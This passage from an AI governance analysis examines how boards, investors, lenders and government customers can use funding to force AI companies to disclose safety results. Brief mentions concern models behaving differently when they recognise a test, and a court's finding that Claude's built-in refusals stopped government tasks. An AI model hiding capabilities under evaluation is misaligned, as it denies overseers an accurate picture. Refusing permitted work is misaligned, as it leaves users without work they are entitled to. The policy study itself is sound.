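It is harder to judge how much withholding money would hurt the overseer. Legislators own no shares in the agency whose money they withhold, but directors are responsible for the company they would be slowing down, and competitors would keep training. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' returns in safety decisions, which should make a threat to withhold money more believable. However, OpenAI's nonprofit will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed.

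Suppose finishing the run on time is worth $200 million to the company, and managers see a 90 percent chance that the board will enforce the fence. Staying silent then costs them $180 million on average. If sending routine results costs $1 million in staff time, they will send them. But if they expect the results to lead the committee to demand $500 million in new safeguards, they would do better to give up the last ten days of the run and try to sell the model as it stands on day 90.

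The committee could respond by refusing to approve the release without the results. The company could then lose the income from the whole model, not just the benefit of ten more days of training. A fence and a release veto therefore work better together. The fence can bring routine information to the committee earlier, and the veto gives the company a financial reason not to abandon the fenced compute.

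In this example, the compute becomes available when the committee receives the results, even if they are alarming. The committee would have to respond to bad results with its other powers, such as requiring new safeguards. Managers know this, so they still have a reason to fear disclosure even though it releases the compute.

The last condition, being able to tell whether disclosure was complete, is probably the hardest for a company board to meet. Part-time directors can confirm that three sets of results arrived, but they will struggle to tell whether the testers gave the model enough time and the right tools, or whether the model behaved differently because it recognized the test. The copy from day 75 also lacks anything the model learns in the last 25 days, so the committee would want new tests before release.

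OpenAI's nonprofit could use its right to resources to get technical staff for this work, since its own board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs. The committee would also benefit from hearing directly from employees who know which tests the company ran. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety and alignment, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right, the committee is now less likely to hear that a result is missing.

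## Money promised in advance to safety work

A board can also promise its safety teams money or compute in advance. Executives who dislike a team's findings then can't withhold those resources, but the team still can't make colleagues share information.

A guarantee may still help indirectly, since a team with its own chips can run tests instead of asking for someone else's results. The team also needs a copy of the model to test. If the group training a new model won't share early versions, a well-funded safety team may spend months studying older ones.

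OpenAI made the best-known guarantee of this kind, but by most accounts its safety team never received the promised compute.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Leike wrote that this was "not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

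The team's research plan depended on the promised resources. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to see whether its methods would catch them.

Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had received nothing close to 20 percent. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him it got its compute through the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between those reviews, but executives routinely turned them down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither answered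 Kahn's questions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work, which left the team without the only member who had enough influence to argue for its compute. But another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

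Both accounts could be true, since a shortage can exist from the start and then get worse. But the dissenting account is more damaging to the pledge, because it would mean OpenAI had not built the 20 percent into its budget even when Sutskever was there to ask for it.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. The company did not respond to Kahn. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in a public post and said safety work had to keep improving "to match the stakes of each new model." They favored testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones.

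In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* that, according to four people who had worked on or closely with the team, it actually got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. The passage appears in *OpenAI #16*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. A researcher on the team added that most of this compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips." The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

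Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool." If so, it benefited OpenAI by helping the company keep staff, even though the team did not benefit.

Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both Kahn and the *New Yorker*, so the two reports may not be fully independent. Former members of a disbanded team also have reason to be bitter. Still, the sources agree on the main point, and OpenAI could have answered it with its records of who used which chips.

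### A share of what?

It is unclear how much compute OpenAI promised. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. The South China Morning Post reported the pledge as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years," which could include chips the company had not yet bought.

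Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 units in the following year, and then increased its total use 2.5-fold a year. The growth rate is an assumption, but fast growth is realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year before, so its use was growing faster than the world total.

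| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute, in units | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 | 2,538 |
| Safety share if OpenAI gives 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 20 |
| Safety share if it gives 20 units every year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 80 |
| Safety share if it gives 20 percent of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 508 |

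Under the most generous reading, OpenAI promised about 25 times as much compute as under the least generous one. The least generous reading fits the words "secured to date" best. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise as worded while giving the problem 0.3 percent of its compute in the fourth year.

The reported 1 to 2 percent is less than the 5 percent that an equal split would have required in the first year. But the pledge did not require equal installments. OpenAI could have said that most of the compute would come later, and nobody could have proved otherwise until July 2027, more than three years after the team was gone.

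Two other details make a breach harder to prove. OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected "many teams to contribute." Work outside the Superalignment team might therefore have counted. Because the pledge covered compute secured by July 2023, the company could also arguably have met it with its oldest chips.

None of this excuses the company for refusing the requests, since it had used a large number to recruit people to the team. But it does mean that the pledge gave Leike very little to cite when he argued with Murati.

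### Guarantees with more behind them

US law gives stronger protection to a company's outside auditors. Before 2002, executives often strongly influenced which auditor was chosen and how much it was paid. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which added section 10A(m) to the Securities Exchange Act.

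Under that section, a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, hires the auditor and oversees its work. The company must provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee," to pay the auditor and any advisers the committee hires. If the company refuses, the stock exchange can remove its shares from trading, usually after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

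This has not made audits reliably good. In 2023, inspectors from the US audit regulator found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, though the inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier ones. The funding rule's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of the act's other rules, such as the one requiring chief executives to certify their companies' accounts.

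Audit committees get information mostly because a listed company has to file audited accounts, and an auditor who can't see the records can refuse to sign the accounts. Guaranteed funding pays for someone competent to ask questions, but executives answer them because the auditor can refuse to sign. The funding rule now covers Anthropic as a listed company, but the committee it protects oversees the company's accounts and has no particular duty to check its models.

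The attorneys general of California and Delaware, rather than a stock exchange, would have to enforce the OpenAI nonprofit's similar right to resources from the company.

Meta protected its Oversight Board by putting the board's funding in an irrevocable trust. The board, a group of outside experts, reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. The trust, which pays the board's staff and members, received $130 million from Meta in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta chose both sums, but it can't take the money back if the board embarrasses it, and the trustees are legally bound to spend it on the board.

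The board has used this independence to criticize Meta in public, but its guaranteed funding did not ensure that the company was candid with it. When the board was reviewing Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, it asked Facebook, as Meta was then called, about "cross-check," a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. Facebook said the system affected only a small number of decisions. That September the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from leaked documents, that it covered millions of users. The board, which learned the program's scale from this leak, then said that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming."

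A trust can also run out of money. Nothing obliges Meta to refill it, so the board still has some reason to stay on good terms with the company if it wants to exist in ten years. The board cut staff in 2024.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers more than money. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree that their management bodies will oversee the resources given to people responsible for managing severe risks. Those resources must suit the risks, and they include staff, money, compute and "access to information and knowledge." A safety team with a large budget but no access to test results would therefore lack something the code calls for.

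The code sets no percentage, so each company decides what is appropriate, and the Commission's AI Office can question the decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act, the law behind the code, is binding, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the act's rules on these models. The Commission gained that power only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether it will challenge a company for underfunding a safety team. To do so, an official would have to argue that, say, 2 percent was too little for the risks, which is much harder than showing that a company had spent less than a fixed percentage.

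### Proposals for a fixed share

In October 2023, a group of researchers including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

Recent proposals usually concern compute instead of money. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government require AI companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The main purpose is to slow capability work, so the safety requirement is partly a way to direct chips to other uses.

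ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants companies to commit now to a 25 percent share that begins later, when models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. (GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released this fall, scored 169.) The figure of 25 percent comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of construction costs. It's a loose analogy, and ptd admits that the way the proposal converts index points into danger is "heavily simplified and inaccurate." But the post addresses a real difficulty, which is that companies may accept a costly duty more easily if it starts in the future.

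The usual objection to any fixed share is that a company can meet it by relabeling work. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for research, with 6 going to work that is clearly about safety and 74 to making models more capable. The other 20 go to work that does both, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, which makes it safer and also easier to sell. If the company promises 25 percent for safety, it can count 19 of the mixed units as safety work and announce that it has met the target without having changed any experiments.

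To avoid arguments about what counts as safety work, Lifland and colleagues would have auditors check that the company publishes all the code and results from the compute promised to safety, with limited exceptions. The auditors would not judge whether the work is really about safety. Executives would be reluctant to use this compute for valuable product research, because competitors could copy what was published.

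Requiring publication would probably deter the most profitable kinds of cheating. It would do less to prevent useless work, since a company could fill its quota with large, dull experiments that nobody wants to copy. Some real safety research, such as tests of how well a model can help someone build a biological weapon, also can't be published in full, so someone would have to decide which projects are exempt.

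Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead count work as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. They would limit that category rather than set a minimum for safety. In the example above, all 20 mixed units would count against the company. This stricter rule would discourage some good safety research, because the methods that companies are most willing to adopt often improve the product. Dean and Larsen concede that a precise definition is hard to give, and misclassified work is among the loopholes that worry them most.

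*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether it makes sense to fix a share for safety before anyone knows which safety research will work. It uses an economic model in which a company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among the constant shares Gan tests, committing early does nearly as well as waiting to learn how effective safety research is. The exception is when safety work also makes models more capable, which causes problems even though nobody in the model cheats.

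Gan also asks who should give up the compute. In his main scenario, taking it from customers and using more of it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. Cutting capabilities research as well improves these results by less than one percentage point. The exact figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows well. OpenAI's 2023 pledge did not say which other uses of compute would be cut to supply the 20 percent.

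### What companies disclose

Companies have published little about their safety spending, and the available figures are hard to compare. The most useful comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For the part of that work done by AI, the share was about 12 percent. The data covered one week, from July 13 to July 20.

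Anthropic called its numbers conservative because they left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute used to run its safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for misuse. It added that safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the company's total effort. For example, a team of fifty people reading models' reasoning may need very few chips, and a company that judged the team by its compute would undervalue it.

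Still, one week is a short sample. A single large experiment could move the figure a lot in either direction, and Anthropic chose which week to publish.

The choice of base also matters. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog version of the same proposal, gives the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 4 percent for other research, including safety. Most of the remainder serves customers or sits idle. As a share of research compute alone, the 4 percent is almost 6 percent. A company could honestly publish either number and would presumably prefer the larger.

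*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) concerns closer monitoring that adds about 20 percent to the compute for a training run, or about 17 percent of the new total. This monitoring may well prevent accidents, but it differs from the company's old pledge, despite the similar figure. OpenAI uses the compute to monitor models it is already training, so a researcher with a new idea can't use it for an experiment.

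Outsiders could, in principle, check numbers like these. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are physical objects, and computer systems record which jobs run on them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so they can monitor measures including compute allocation.

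METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of such access and its limits. METR, an outside evaluation group, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know roughly how large the gap is, which is more than an ordinary company summary would tell them.

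### What a checkable pledge would need

Outsiders could check a pledge only if it specified the total from which the percentage is taken. "Ten percent of the compute used for research and development this quarter" is much clearer than "20 percent of what we've secured to date," and the amount pledged grows with the company. The count should also adjust for chip quality. Dean and Larsen would convert all compute into a common unit, so that an hour on a chip one-third as fast counts as a third of an hour. A company could then use old hardware but would have to provide more of it.

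The period over which a promise is measured should be short. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). A fixed sum avoids the confusion over shares, but Nvidia could still deliver most of it near the end of the five years. Quarterly minimums would have exposed OpenAI's shortfall by the fall of 2023, while Sutskever was still there to object.

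No definition of safety research will be perfect, but a company can publish one in advance and report mixed work separately. Dean and Larsen also suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. Readers could then judge whether the labels are reasonable. An executive who relabeled 19 units of product research would have to expect some of it to appear in the sample.

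The auditor needs the underlying records of chip use, and should answer to the board or its safety committee instead of the executives whose numbers it is checking. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* for regular reports that auditors verify, if possible with government support. Precision will be a problem at first. Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tries to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than all the compute their example company uses for research outside capabilities. Auditors could tell a 25 percent share from a 5 percent share, but perhaps not 6 percent from 4.

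Finally, the promise needs a remedy and a named person or body who can use it. Dean and Larsen would put the figures in the safety framework that California law requires of large AI developers, and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement can bring liability. This would punish a company for lying about the share, but not for openly admitting that it missed the target.

A board could handle that with its own rules. Suppose a company promises its safety teams 10 percent of its research compute each quarter. It uses 1,000 units for research, but the teams receive only 60 instead of 100. The missing 40 would carry over, so if research grows to 1,250 units in the next quarter, the teams would be due 165. The board's safety committee could refuse to let the next large training run begin until the teams had received the missing 40. The company would then be withholding compute from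 its own managers to enforce the guarantee, which would give them a good reason to provide the missing units.

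## Conditions set by investors, lenders and government customers

Investors, lenders and large customers can set conditions before funding an AI company. They are outside the company, so its executives can't dismiss them or cut their budgets. But each of them controls only part of its funding, and safety is rarely their main goal.

### How a financing contract creates leverage

An investor has the most leverage before it pays. The contract normally lists conditions that the company must meet before closing, the day the money changes hands. The investor may also divide the money into installments, called tranches, and set conditions for each one. A company that has planned its spending around the next tranche has a strong reason to meet its conditions.

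Once the money is paid, an investor's or lender's leverage comes from covenants, which are promises whose breach gives it stated rights. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) describes the main types in loan agreements. Affirmative covenants require the borrower to take actions such as paying its taxes. Those that require it to send the lender regular reports are called information covenants. Negative covenants forbid actions such as selling off assets, and financial covenants limit accounting measures such as debt.

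A borrower that breaks a covenant is in default even if it has made every payment. The lender may then demand the whole loan back at once and refuse to lend any more, but it rarely does. It usually grants a waiver, which excuses the breach, and uses the negotiations to get stricter terms.

Nini and colleagues give the example of Digital Generation Systems, which was over its debt limit at the end of September 2005. Its lenders granted a waiver but cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, added one percentage point to its interest rate, and halved its allowance for capital spending. They also began checking that allowance every quarter instead of every year. The company was not close to bankruptcy, and its cash flow was very strong the next year.

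A fence usually releases all of the withheld money or none of it. Lenders can match the penalty to the breach, so borrowers have more reason to expect one.

### What companies do after a breach

*How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) studied US companies whose loan covenants required them to keep a minimum net worth or a minimum current ratio, which is the ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. The data, from 1994 to 2005, included 1,100 companies with a net worth covenant and 499 with a current ratio covenant. About a third of each group broke the covenant at some point.

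A company in trouble would probably cut investment anyway, so Chava and Roberts looked for a sudden change in investment at the covenant's limit. If a company must keep a net worth of $1 billion, its business should be much the same at $950 million as at $1.05 billion, except that at $950 million the lender can intervene. Chava and Roberts found that investment fell by about 13 percent after a breach.

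Companies with a single lender cut their quarterly investment by 2.3 percent of their capital, while those with a large group of lenders cut it by 0.3 percent. A single lender can intervene without persuading anyone else, which may explain some of the gap. Chava and Roberts suggest instead that borrowers with many lenders need less discipline.

Companies with a lot of cash also cut investment more than companies with little, which is surprising because savings should protect a borrower. Chava and Roberts think the lenders were stopping managers from wasting spare cash. A lender that knows about the savings can also demand repayment out of them, whereas the spy satellite agency's hidden reserve could have protected it from Congress.

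Covenant breaches can also change who runs a company. Nini and colleagues found that nearly 40 percent of US public companies broke a financial covenant at some point between 1996 and 2008. The chance that a company would force out its chief executive was steady at around 1.5 percent before a breach and rose to roughly 4 percent in the quarter after it. *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence* (Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano, 2018) found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24 percent after breaches, and that most of the new directors had links to creditors.

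This is good evidence that covenants change what companies do, but the lenders in these studies wanted their money back, and cuts in the borrowers' investment helped them get it. There is less evidence on disclosure. Several commercial lenders told Chava and Roberts that they watch a borrower more closely after a breach, for example by asking for monthly or weekly reports instead of quarterly ones. Those reports cover the borrower's compliance with its loan, which is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

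Lenders could even weaken an AI company's safety work. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*, which uses US Census Bureau data on individual workplaces, found that companies that breached their loan terms cut jobs and investment in noncore businesses and at less productive sites. A lender that wanted an AI company to save money might see safety research as noncore. The cuts occurred mainly where the key lenders had experience in the industry, so expertise seems to matter for lenders as it does for congressional committees.

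### Environmental and social conditions

Some lenders already set conditions about harm to other people. Many large banks follow the Equator Principles, standards for financing projects such as dams and mines. Borrowers promise in the loan agreement to carry out an environmental and social plan and report on it at least once a year. For the riskiest projects, an independent consultant checks the reports. If a borrower breaks these promises and doesn't correct the problem within an agreed period, the bank may declare a default.

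The penalty is much weaker in a sustainability-linked loan, whose interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets targets such as lower emissions. The rate often changes by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. On a $1 billion loan, a change of 0.05 points comes to $500,000 a year, a small sum for most large companies. Missing the target usually doesn't count as a default.

Lenders do sometimes carry out a threat to cancel funding. In December 2015, the World Bank canceled its funding for a road project in Uganda after allegations that construction workers had sexually abused girls living nearby. Local residents had complained to the bank, whose own supervision had missed the problem. A lender that relies only on the borrower's reports could easily miss a similar problem.

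### SoftBank's condition

Conditional funding has already influenced a major decision at an AI company. On March 31, 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion of which it planned to pass on to other investors.

According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would get $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion more in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI completed a recapitalization by the end of 2025, or in certain circumstances by early 2026. OpenAI therefore stood to lose up to $20 billion, half of the total.

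In October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalization, which changed how it divided its profits among investors and the nonprofit that controlled it. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, bringing its own share of the investment to $30 billion, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

The condition SoftBank set had a clear deadline and a large penalty, and SoftBank could easily tell whether OpenAI had met it. But the condition probably affected the timing of OpenAI's restructuring more than the decision to do it, because the company already wanted to. California's attorney general told Fortune that his office had been investigating OpenAI's plans for a year and a half, so the plans were about a year older than the condition. The new structure also made it easier to raise money from other investors.

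SoftBank's funding condition may also have strengthened the position of the attorneys general. A long court fight with them could have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion of SoftBank's investment, which gave the company another reason to accept the safety commitments they wanted. The talks were private, so this is only an inference from the dates and terms.

SoftBank's 2025 announcement includes no safety condition. In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, subject to "customary closing conditions," according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It scheduled the money in $10 billion tranches (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026). The public terms of these deals therefore don't show funding being tied to safety, but most investment contracts are private, so such a condition could exist without outsiders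 knowing.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft keeps its rights to some of OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until an independent panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. The term concerns commercial rights, not safety, but it shows that an AI company and its investor will let outside experts' judgment of a model decide how long the investor keeps those rights.

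### A sample safety covenant

Suppose an investor promises an AI company $10 billion in four quarterly payments of $2.5 billion. Before each payment, the company must deliver a report approved by its board's safety committee. The report covers the company's most capable models, including unreleased ones. It lists the tests that staff planned and completed, the results, any serious incidents, and any disagreements within the committee.

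If the report is late, the investor withholds the tranche until the report arrives. After 90 days the investor may cancel that tranche. The investor can waive the condition only in writing, with a copy to the safety committee, so that nobody can drop it without the committee's knowledge.

How well the covenant works depends first on whether the company can get money elsewhere. If it can borrow $2.5 billion at 8 percent interest, a 30-day delay costs it about $16 million. The value of the withheld money in the earlier model (F) is then $16 million, not $2.5 billion. With a 90 percent chance that the investor holds firm, the company expects to lose about $15 million by staying silent. That is enough to make it send a routine report, but not one likely to lead to expensive new safeguards. A company that couldn't borrow would have far more to lose, because it might miss a payment for chips.

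An investor that pays in tranches can easily withhold part of the money while the rest of the company's work continues. But a delay could lower the value of shares the investor already owns, so the investor would probably hold back one payment for a few weeks and hesitate to cancel it.

The penalty ends once the company delivers the report, even if the report contains bad news. The investor would therefore need a separate right to act on a dangerous result, such as by asking for an outside review before the next tranche. If the investor could refuse payment whenever it disliked a result, executives would have more reason to avoid running the test.

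Few investors employ people who can judge whether such a report is complete, so the contract should include funding for an independent auditor with access to the company's compute records. The contract could also require the company to state that the report leaves out no serious incident. If that statement were false, the investor could sue for breach of contract.

After the fourth tranche, the investor has no more money to withhold. A lender keeps its leverage until the loan ends, because it can demand early repayment. It could also require a report whenever the company takes a certain step, such as starting a very large training run. High-yield loans and bonds often have financial limits that similarly apply only when the borrower takes a certain step, such as taking on new debt. *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli, 2023) found that investment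 fell suddenly and significantly once borrowers triggered these limits, although many people consider them weak.

### Would an investor insist?

AI companies need a lot of outside money. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a securities filing in November 2026. The $117 billion it expected to raise that month would cover about 13 percent of those commitments. Revenue from customers may cover much of the rest, but if the company has to borrow or sell more shares, the lenders or investors in each new deal could ask for a safety covenant.

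Investors have some reason to ask for quarterly safety reports, which might give them warning of a serious accident that could destroy much of a company's value. But they can't lose more than they invested, while an accident could do far more damage to other people. They also make money when the company grows quickly, so any delay that a safety report leads to costs them money.

A strict investor may also lose the deal, because a company with several competing offers can choose an investor that doesn't ask for a report, even if it offers a slightly lower price. Some investors have provided large sums and received very little control. Court documents obtained by the *New York Times* in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seats. Several large investors could solve this problem by demanding the same covenant, as long as no other investor was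 willing to replace them.

An investor with its own debts to repay has less freedom to delay a company's growth over a missing report. SoftBank, for example, arranged a $40 billion loan mainly to pay for its 2026 investment in OpenAI, according to its *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

Ordinary shareholders in a listed company have even less leverage. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on a stock exchange usually pays another shareholder, so selling them later takes no money away from the company. If many people sell, the share price falls and it becomes more expensive for the company to raise money. No small shareholder can negotiate a covenant alone, and small shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders.

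### Government purchasing

Government purchasing is the closest thing to public control over AI companies' funding. Congress funds the purchases, and agencies can refuse to buy from a company that rejects their terms.

The Defense Department has learned about some AI models as a customer. It and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, before approving it for operational use, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also went through 18 months of vetting to get clearance for classified work. But these checks cover products that the department wants to use, so it learns little from them about models that the company keeps for its own staff.

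The government is also a fairly small customer. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, less than 0.2 percent of what the company expected to raise in November 2026. Losing that agreement alone would have done Anthropic little financial harm.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In fall 2025 the department used its position as a customer to push Anthropic to let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

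On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would stop other agencies and the department's partners from working with it. He would also designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. He said he might also use the Defense Production Act, a law on national defense supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

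After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The Pentagon later canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to an April order from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

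Anthropic estimated that these penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million originally at stake. The company still refused, saying that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." In the terms of the earlier model, the threat was large and believable, but the company valued the restrictions more than what it stood to lose.

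Carrying out the threat also had a disadvantage for the government. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official negotiating with Anthropic wrote to its chief executive that the two sides were "very close." The National Security Agency began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model, in April, according to news reports cited by the California court.

The courts have disagreed about whether the penalties were legal. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans, and found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2 to 1. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, according to Stanciuc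 (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Part of the disagreement is about what a supplier can do after delivering a model. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had it. The appeals court pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Both findings can be true, because a model trained to refuse some requests can do so without anyone at the company intervening.

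Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in the appeal, argued that a supplier should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations." Anthropic said it had never objected to any particular military operation and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin accepted that the department could choose its own vendor. The stronger objection is to the penalties that went beyond refusing to buy, because a private customer could not have imposed them.

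On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

When Anthropic refused the department's terms, a competitor accepted them, so the department still had a supplier. An agency that demanded more safety information could also turn to another company, but only if at least one was willing to provide it. The agency would be more likely to find one if every agency set the same condition. Hegseth set a common condition within his department in January 2026, when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in all its contracts for AI services.

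Congress could use a rider to forbid all federal agencies to buy AI from any company that hasn't shown federal evaluators the test results for its most capable models, including unreleased ones. No supplier could then win a federal contract by offering less information than its rivals. But a president who wants fewer restrictions might veto the bill. A company with enough private customers could also give up its government sales and keep the results to itself.

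## Access obtained by law or agreement

A company that gives up a contract is freed from the customer's conditions but is still bound by the law. Congress gets much of its information about secret programs without threatening to cut budgets. Whether an overseer needs control of funding at all depends on how well laws and agreements work when an agency or company would rather not answer.

### Congress's other tools

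Congress has sometimes obtained documents just by asking. In 1791 an army under General Arthur St. Clair lost a battle against Native American tribes in Ohio, and 657 of his 1,400 men died. Fisher writes that the House set up a committee the next year to investigate the defeat. President George Washington's cabinet decided that he could withhold papers if releasing them would injure the public, but found none that would. The case was easy to settle because nobody in the cabinet wanted to withhold the papers.

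The intelligence committees can invoke the agencies' legal duty to keep them "fully and currently informed." The duty covers significant planned activities and significant failures, and agencies must also provide material the committees request. But agencies are to do this with due regard for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which gives officials an argument for withholding information. The law sets no penalty for failing to inform the committees.

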